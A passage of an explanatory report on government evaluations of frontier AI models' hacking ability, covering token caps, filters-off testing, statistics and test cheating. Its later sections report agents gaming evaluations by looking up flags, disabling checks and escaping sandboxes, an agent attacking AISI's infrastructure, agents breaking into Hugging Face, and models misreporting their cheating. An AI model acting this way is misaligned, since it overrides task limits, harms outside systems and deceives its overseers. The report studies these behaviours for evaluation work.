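| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Weights due days later |

Closed American models do appear in the later reports, to show how far behind the Chinese models are. NIST's September 2025 evaluation used 19 benchmarks to compare the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4, and gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly eight months behind the American frontier, and that GLM-5.2 was level in overall ability with GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier.

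The AI Action Plan explains much of this pattern, because it directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Publishing is also easier when anyone can download the model, since no developer has shared it in confidence. As a result, the public knows more about CAISI's findings on Chinese models than about its findings on the American models that companies gave it before release.

### Executive Order 14409 and an unpublished framework

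In early June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a separate, classified process for assessing the hacking ability of new models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials develops a secret benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. A model that does becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before the first outside users get it.

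The first users are "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use it. Participation is voluntary. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days.

The Federation mainly objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also notes that trusted partners have no public criteria to meet. A company the government turns down can't tell whether it failed a requirement or whether officials preferred a competitor.

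The order also led to a voluntary testing framework. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

This makes it hard to say where CAISI's job ends and the NSA's begins. Formally, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and the NSA's director decides which models cross the classified threshold. CAISI also has some role in the new framework, but the details are not public. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

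Several people in or near the White House also have a say. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doesn't directly oversee testing, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes him as the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

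### When the reports stopped, and why

The first known instruction to stop publishing dates from June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, based on unnamed sources, which said that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

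Yet both July assessments came out after that instruction. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but it gives Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the public version later. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, and NIST updated it on 12 August. No later public assessment of a particular model is known. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the AP reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

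The June pause may therefore have covered only American models, or only unreleased models, with reports on Chinese models ending some weeks later. Or officials may have made exceptions for the two July reports. The administration has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown.

The reason is also uncertain. The Journal linked the pause to worries that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Those worries are a good reason to keep some details secret, such as a working exploit or the prompt that produced it, but a weaker reason to withhold overall scores, particularly as AISI had published its own results for Mythos Preview in April. The explanation also fits poorly with the July reports. If officials mainly feared that a report would point attackers to a useful model, they had more reason to hold back the one on Kimi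 K3, because its weights were about to become public and its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. A wish to control information about American models while the new framework took shape would explain the pattern better, though no official is known to have given that reason.

The pause had a limited effect on closed American models, because CAISI had published no known report devoted to one since December 2024. The public mainly stood to lose the comparison scores and the chance that reports like those from 2024 would return.

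### Closer to the White House

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Control has moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October) cites a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

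Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that are awkward for the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others see the change as a chance for CAISI to gain standing and perhaps funding. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to those making decisions about AI.

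There is more evidence for part of the critics' case than for the hopeful view. Cairncross was among the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, and he is now one of the two people to whom its senior staff would report. This suggests that the new arrangement won't bring the reports back soon. His role doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding, and the Associated Press reports no such case. The hopeful view may still be right, since a small centre with no permanent head could well benefit from a powerful patron, but the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November.

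The centre's purpose is also in doubt if companies arrange their own checks. On 29 September leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for internal monitoring teams, independent outside assessments and board committees to receive the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that this leaves the role of government testing unclear. One argument for government testing is that a company can dismiss an assessor it has hired or limit what that assessor sees. A company can also refuse testing by CAISSI, but it can't choose a more agreeable government tester.

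### What nobody can check in an unpublished test

The GLM-5.2 report gives details of CAISI's method that help readers interpret the scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. On a well-known programming benchmark, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. CAISI also tested a compressed version of the model, and reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had distorted the scores.

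Readers can also look for problems that the testers don't mention. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the GLM-5.2 report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but 24.4% in the Kimi K3 assessment. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, so something in the set-up or the scoring may have changed between the two reports. The discrepancy doesn't alter the ranking of the models, but until someone explains it, a three-point gap between two models on this benchmark would mean little.

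If CAISI tests a model but doesn't publish the report, outsiders cannot tell what the score means. A low score might mean that the model is weak, or that a classifier was on, the token budget was too small or a test machine was broken. A high score might mean that the model found the answers, a problem discussed in a post on cheating on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Officials who see only the score may not know the cause either, even though they may be deciding whether to allow the model's release. Even a published score can hide mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a serious error along the way, which testers will miss unless they check every step.

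Some secrecy does make tests better, because it stops developers from preparing a model for them. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, keeps its data private for this reason. Its 600 questions have answers that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. In July, Kelley's (2026) *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reported that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform also grades models on exclusive data.

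Scale kept the questions private but described the test and its overall results. CAISI could do the same for closed American models by publishing the configuration, budget and scores without the exploits. Where even that is too sensitive, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified assessments. These centres have staff and facilities for secret work and don't depend on AI developers for money. Their checks could catch a faulty test before officials acted on it, though the public would still have to take the result on trust. The checks would also take time, which could be a problem with a 30-day window.

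## Tests with the filters off: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated network

In spring 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with a cap of 100 million tokens. The scores depend heavily on that cap and on whether the developer's classifiers were on. AISI did not state the classifier setting in its April report on Mythos Preview, but the classifiers were probably off, because it later described testing with them off as "standard in our cyber testing".

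### Why testers switch the filters off

With a filter on, an attack succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the model then manages to carry it out. The measured success rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(not blocked) × P(success if not blocked)

Suppose a filter lets through 5% of attacks and the model succeeds in 60% of those. The measured success rate is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. A weaker model with no filter that succeeds in 3% of attacks would get the same score. But if someone found a jailbreak that got 90% of attacks past the filter, the first model's success rate would rise to 54%, while the weaker model's would stay at 3%.

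Long tasks make the problem worse, because the filter has more chances to interrupt. Suppose a filter has a 5% chance of blocking each step of a 32-step attack, and a single block ends the run. Only about 19% of runs would avoid a block (0.95 to the 32nd power), however skilled the model was. A tester would see mostly failures and learn little from them about the model.

Even with the classifiers off, a model may still refuse a task because of its training. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, mainly those that involved taking a program apart to see how it works. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

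Testers also want to know the unfiltered success rate because filters can fail or change. A developer might loosen a classifier that blocks too many legitimate users, or give some customers a version with weaker protections. Attackers might find a new jailbreak, or steal the model's weights and run it without the classifier. Each of these would change the first probability in the formula, possibly overnight, but not the second. A government that knows the second can estimate in advance how serious such a failure would be.

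### What anyone can download a few months later

A filters-off test also gives an early view of what people will be able to do once similar models are free to download. After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often easily remove the model's trained refusals. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the best downloadable models are now about as good at hacking as the best closed models were four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025.

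AISI based the shorter end of this range on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The longer end comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges. The number of steps a model completes also doesn't show whether it stalled because it couldn't perform a particular attack or because it lost track of a long plan.

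The real lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the downloadable models. AISI also checked whether the small token cap had distorted the comparison. Each downloadable model still matched the same closed models with 50 million tokens and AISI's full set of 96 tasks.

The lag may not stay this short. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a large jump over the models GLM-5.2 had caught up with, and AISI does not claim that downloadable models will match that jump after the same delay. In July, Kimi K3 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier, but UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

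### The objection that the public cannot use such a model

The main objection to filters-off tests is that they measure a version of the model that ordinary people can't get. AISI agrees that its test conditions differ from those of public release. A headline that a model can take over a company network may therefore lead people to think any subscriber can use it that way, and governments could restrict a product because of something its public version refuses to do.

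A related argument appears in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of attacks. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do without filters, because developers usually release frontier models with them. The filters might have prevented a catastrophe, but it is also possible that real networks are harder to attack than simulated ones, or that few criminals tried.

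The objection is therefore right about how people should use the results, but it isn't a reason to leave the filters on during testing. To estimate the risk from the public version, a government needs a safeguard test as well as a capability test. It can't multiply the two results, because the chance of getting past a filter depends on who is trying. An amateur might get through once in a hundred attempts, while a specialist with a working jailbreak might get through almost every time.

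Removing filters also creates a safety risk, because an unfiltered agent with open internet access can harm real people, as AISI discovered in July.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. They lead through a network of about 20 computers in four subnets, or separate sections. The agent has instructions to attack and starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in from outside.

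AISI put vulnerabilities in the network, and nobody defends it. In its April report, AISI said it would also test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, because tests on undefended networks will stop showing differences between the best models as their abilities improve.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, also in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten.

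| Model | Attempts that finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, never finished but completed 16 steps on average. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. Much of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the few runs that got past the point where agents usually stall. The step count is a rough measure of skill because the steps must be done in order, and an agent stuck on one hard step can't show whether it could do the later ones.

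### What ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table show how much uncertainty ten attempts leave. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated experiments, would include the true success rate about 95% of the time. For small numbers of runs, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 31% to 83% for six in ten.

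The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both Mythos Preview checkpoints could have the same true success rate, for example 45%. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so a direct comparison is more reliable. The two checkpoints finished nine of their 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. These runs therefore don't show that the newer checkpoint was better, let alone twice as good.

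Other evidence suggests that the later checkpoint was better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the first checkpoint did not finish. But AISI would have needed many more attempts to show a difference on The Last Ones alone. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The equal scores of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint don't show that the two models were equally good either, because each score is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could also be due to chance. If two equally good models had finished three of 20 attempts between them, all three successes would have gone to the same model about 21% of the time. Mythos Preview's higher average number of steps is some additional evidence that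 it was stronger, because the average also reflects progress in the failed runs.

These limits matter a great deal when someone ranks models or claims that a new version has improved, but less when the question is whether a model can do the task at all, since one genuine success is enough to show that. The intervals also reflect only chance variation between attempts on one network. A hundred attempts on The Last Ones would give a precise success rate there, but would not show how the model would do on a company network with a different layout.

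UK AISI has since released optstop, a tool that helps testers decide how many runs to do. According to AISI, it continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers can then spend less on tasks that a model always passes or always fails, and use the savings for more attempts at the tasks in between.

### How a token cap hides ability

A larger token budget used to rarely change an agent's score. Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and with extra tokens they mostly kept doing so. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI did the work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

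Each organisation tested older and newer models on some of its private hacking tasks, with far larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. A model can take in only so much text at once, so AISI also used compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work to make room for more.

Success rates kept rising as the token budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve. The recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

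AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain required more tokens than the last. If each doubling added three percentage points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, would add about 13 points. Gaining another 13 points would require raising the budget to a billion tokens.

At 50 million tokens, a single attempt still cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60. A full run on The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. A criminal gang could easily afford this, so a test that stops at a much smaller budget doesn't realistically reflect what attackers can pay for. Testers pay more in total because they need to make several attempts at each of many tasks.

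Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, ten attempts at $85 each with three successes would cost about $283 per success. Cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost. It is less suitable for finding the most a model can do, because a hostile state might be willing to pay more than the minimum.

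Results on The Last Ones show how much a token cap can understate a model's ability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model finished the test with a budget under 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, as it did in most runs of some older models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both have scored zero out of ten.

AISI also found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens. It looked at 78 hacking tasks of its own and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task it took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed. The relationship was roughly a power law:

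tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ

Here c is a constant and b lies between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a 20-hour task needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The fit is loose, but in general a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of human work takes billions.

A fixed token cap therefore lowers scores most on the longest tasks. An agent may have plenty of tokens to crack one badly encrypted file but run out halfway through attacking a network. This is a particular problem for government testers because real attacks are usually more like the network task.

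### When extra tokens stop helping

A cap is less of a concern if the agent's score has levelled off before reaching it. To check this, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how steeply the score was still rising at the end of the test. If y(t) is the average score after t tokens, the slope at the cap is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

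The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a score as level if g was below one, meaning the last doubling of the token budget added less than about 0.3 points.

By this measure, all ten models that AISI ran on its narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores understate what they could do. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the skill to go further. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off near the top.

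That last result differs from AISI's finding for the first checkpoint, whose score was still rising at the cap. It suggests that something other than a shortage of tokens stopped the newer checkpoint in the runs it didn't finish. But McFadyen and colleagues used only five runs per model for this comparison, so the levelling-off could be partly due to chance.

They also tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside hacking, to see whether larger budgets help there too. The table compares the largest budget other testers commonly use with the much larger one in this study.

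| Benchmark | Subject | Common budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
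| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their common budgets were already large. This fits AISI's statement that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, since most of that gain comes before the larger common budget is reached.

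HealthBench is the exception. Its common token budget is tiny, yet using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. One explanation is that extra work helps when an agent can check its answer, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit, and a model answering a medical question has no comparable check. If so, token caps are an especially serious problem in hacking tests, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

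But the HealthBench result also depends on how the model uses its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that dividing the same token budget among ten separate attempts and counting the best one would raise the average score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, and by less than three points on FrontierMath. A flat curve for one long attempt therefore doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. However, the higher scores assume that someone can pick the best of ten answers, which may be difficult for a person without medical training.

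### How a token cap changes the apparent speed of progress

AISI tracks progress in hacking with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon under that cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

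AISI keeps the cap low for this measurement because the newest models would otherwise solve nearly every task, leaving no way to calculate a horizon. Using the same cap for every model also makes old and new models comparable. Even with the cap, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap.

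In July, AISI published estimates for the same kind of tasks at different budgets. The best models had a horizon of about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, if the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one.

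The trend changes because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose an older model's horizon is 30 minutes at the small budget and one hour at the large one, while a newer model's goes from two hours to 14. The newer model's horizon is then four times as long as the older one's at the small budget and 14 times as long at the large one. A policymaker who saw only the small-budget results would think that progress had been much slower.

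The 14-hour figure is rough. It exceeds the length of AISI's longest task, which takes a person an estimated 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, relying on expert estimates for the rest. The conclusion that the cap affects the trend is more certain than either horizon estimate. In the March study with Irregular, newer models also gained more from large budgets.

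McFadyen and colleagues examined whether models were improving by solving harder tasks (reach), solving the same tasks more often (reliability) or solving them with fewer tokens (efficiency). A task counted towards reach only if a model solved it in at least two separate attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. On the hacking tasks, newer models improved in all three ways. Across the other benchmarks, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency.

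AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Even a fast-rising average can therefore hide losses on particular skills, which is another reason to look at results task by task.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish scores for a wide range of budgets and compare old and new models at the same budgets. The score at a small budget shows what someone with little money could do, while the score at a large one is more relevant to a state or a rich criminal group. Prices are falling, so many people may soon be able to afford a budget that only a state can afford today. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

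### Experiments in elicitation

Testers can try to get more out of a model by changing the token budget, the prompt or the tools, among other things. In July 2025 AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which sets out how to test whether such changes help. The protocol is meant to measure models at the upper limit of their abilities, so that risk assessments don't rest on an underestimate.

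An elicitation experiment compares a model's results with and without a change. For example, testers who think a notes file would help an agent keep track of a network could run the same tasks with and without the file, keeping the token budget the same. They need enough attempts to tell an improvement from luck, and ten may be too few, as the figures for The Last Ones show. They should also make the final comparison on tasks they did not use while developing the notes file.

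McFadyen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on feedback, in which models could submit many answers to the same question. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, while in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times per condition.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions raised the score by 25 points with feedback and by 9 without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to the final success rate. A tester who tested feedback only on FrontierMath might have wrongly concluded that it was not worth providing.

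Whether the 25-point gain belongs in a risk assessment depends on the situation the test represents. A hacker can see whether an exploit has opened a server, so telling an agent that it has succeeded is fairly realistic in a hacking test. Someone who asks an expert question usually has nobody to tell them that the first six answers were wrong. For that person, the 25-point gain would overstate what they could get from the model, even though the model produced the right answer in the test.

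No protocol can guarantee that testers will find everything a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, used only one fairly simple scaffold. A model may also underperform on purpose, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to detect this. Larger budgets and more attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is, by giving an agent more time to find a way to cheat.

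## Cheating in cyber tests: when a solved task does not show the skill

An agent cheats in a test when it passes by a method the testers did not mean to allow. For example, an agent told to break into a server might find a write-up of the exercise online, copy the flag from it and submit it. The scorer checks only the flag, so the run counts as a success even though the agent never broke into the server.

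The British and American institutes have both searched their own test records for cheating, but they counted different things. Hamin and Edelman's December 2025 post on CAISI's research blog, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, counts runs in which the agent solved the task in a way that made the measurement invalid. UK AISI counts any shortcut an agent takes that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not it works. This difference makes CAISI's rates much lower than AISI's, so the gap does not show that agents cheat less in American tests.

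### Looked-up answers and flawed scorers

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

Internet access makes contamination easier, especially when the exercise is public. Cybench, for instance, has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past hacking competitions, and competitors have posted solutions to many of them. CAISI found three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task with a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which the older o3 did so. In two runs on SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix old bugs in real software, o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

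The effect can be much larger than these few cases suggest. According to CAISI's *Background* to the study, the testing company Scale AI found that models with search tools were looking up benchmark answers. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

Agents can cheat even offline, because the answer may already be on the test machine. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in a configuration file the testers had left accessible. A flawed scorer can also record false successes. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability and prove it by causing a visible effect, such as making a server stop responding. Several models overloaded the server instead, and the scorer recorded a success even though they had not used the vulnerability.

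| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it passed the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

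These percentages are lower bounds, and they are shares of all runs, not just successful ones. If agents had passed 20% of their CVE-Bench runs, a rate of 4.8% would mean that almost a quarter of the passes were false. Averages across models can also hide a large effect on one of them. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five cases of satisfying the tests without a real fix came from o4-mini. That is 1% of o4-mini's runs, and the other four models had no such cases.

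CVE-Bench's developers have since tightened the public version. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that one change closed a shortcut affecting three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag from clues in the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses were right.

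### AISI's count of attempts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports attempts like these in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations and in every model it checked. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises with a defined scope and explicit rules, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

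| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

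Common cheating methods included searching the web for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target (sometimes the one the agent was running on), and probing the test software for the answer. Some agents tried more than one method in a single run. The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet and attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often tried to get around their sandbox's restrictions.

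AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training matters more. CAISI cites an earlier study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, in which more capable models generally cheated more. The researchers built impossible versions of well-known benchmarks, which an agent could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. The two findings are compatible, because a stronger model may be better at finding a shortcut when there is no other way to pass, but need one less often when it can solve the task properly. AISI's sample of five recent models is also too small to rule out a trend.

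AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that the agent could not solve it. The agent kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

That month, OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. METR investigated and concluded in August that they had attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. At first, the agents had appeared to be after a benchmark's solution.

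AISI staff read the transcripts (the full records of what an agent wrote and did) for every capability evaluation that AISI publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has reported, so its rates of 8 to 14% don't mean that its published scores are too high by that amount. This is reassuring about the kinds of cheating that staff recognise, but their count would not include any cheating they missed.

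Asking the model whether it cheated cannot replace this work. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often the models acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, and they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is also unreliable evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls how much it writes. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action. Sometimes a model's reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it did not have full access to their reasoning. The terms of access therefore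 also limit how well testers can look for cheating.

### Three ways to score the same runs

When testers find a run in which the agent cheated, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent passed 40 of 100 runs and cheated in 10 of those 40. The testers could use any of three obvious rules, each based on a different assumption about what would have happened if the agent had not cheated.

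| Treatment of the ten runs | Calculation | Score | Implied guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% | The agent would have passed all ten honestly |
| Count them as failures | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% | It would have passed none |
| Drop them | 30 ÷ 90 | 33% | It would have passed as often as in the other 90 |

If the testers have found all the cheating, the success rate without cheating is between 30% and 40%. Counting the cheating runs as failures avoids crediting the agent with skill it hasn't shown, but it may understate a dangerous ability, which makes it a less cautious choice for a government worried about that ability.

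Dropping the runs may bias the score. If agents cheat mostly on hard tasks, the remaining runs will be mostly on easy tasks and the score will be too high. The score also depends on which runs the testers drop. If the agent had also tried to cheat in 10 of its 60 failed runs, and the testers dropped those too, the score would be 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends discarding runs with cheating if cheating is rare. If it is common and affects many tasks, CAISI suggests adding an automatic check for broken rules to the scoring system and marking runs that break the rules as failures.

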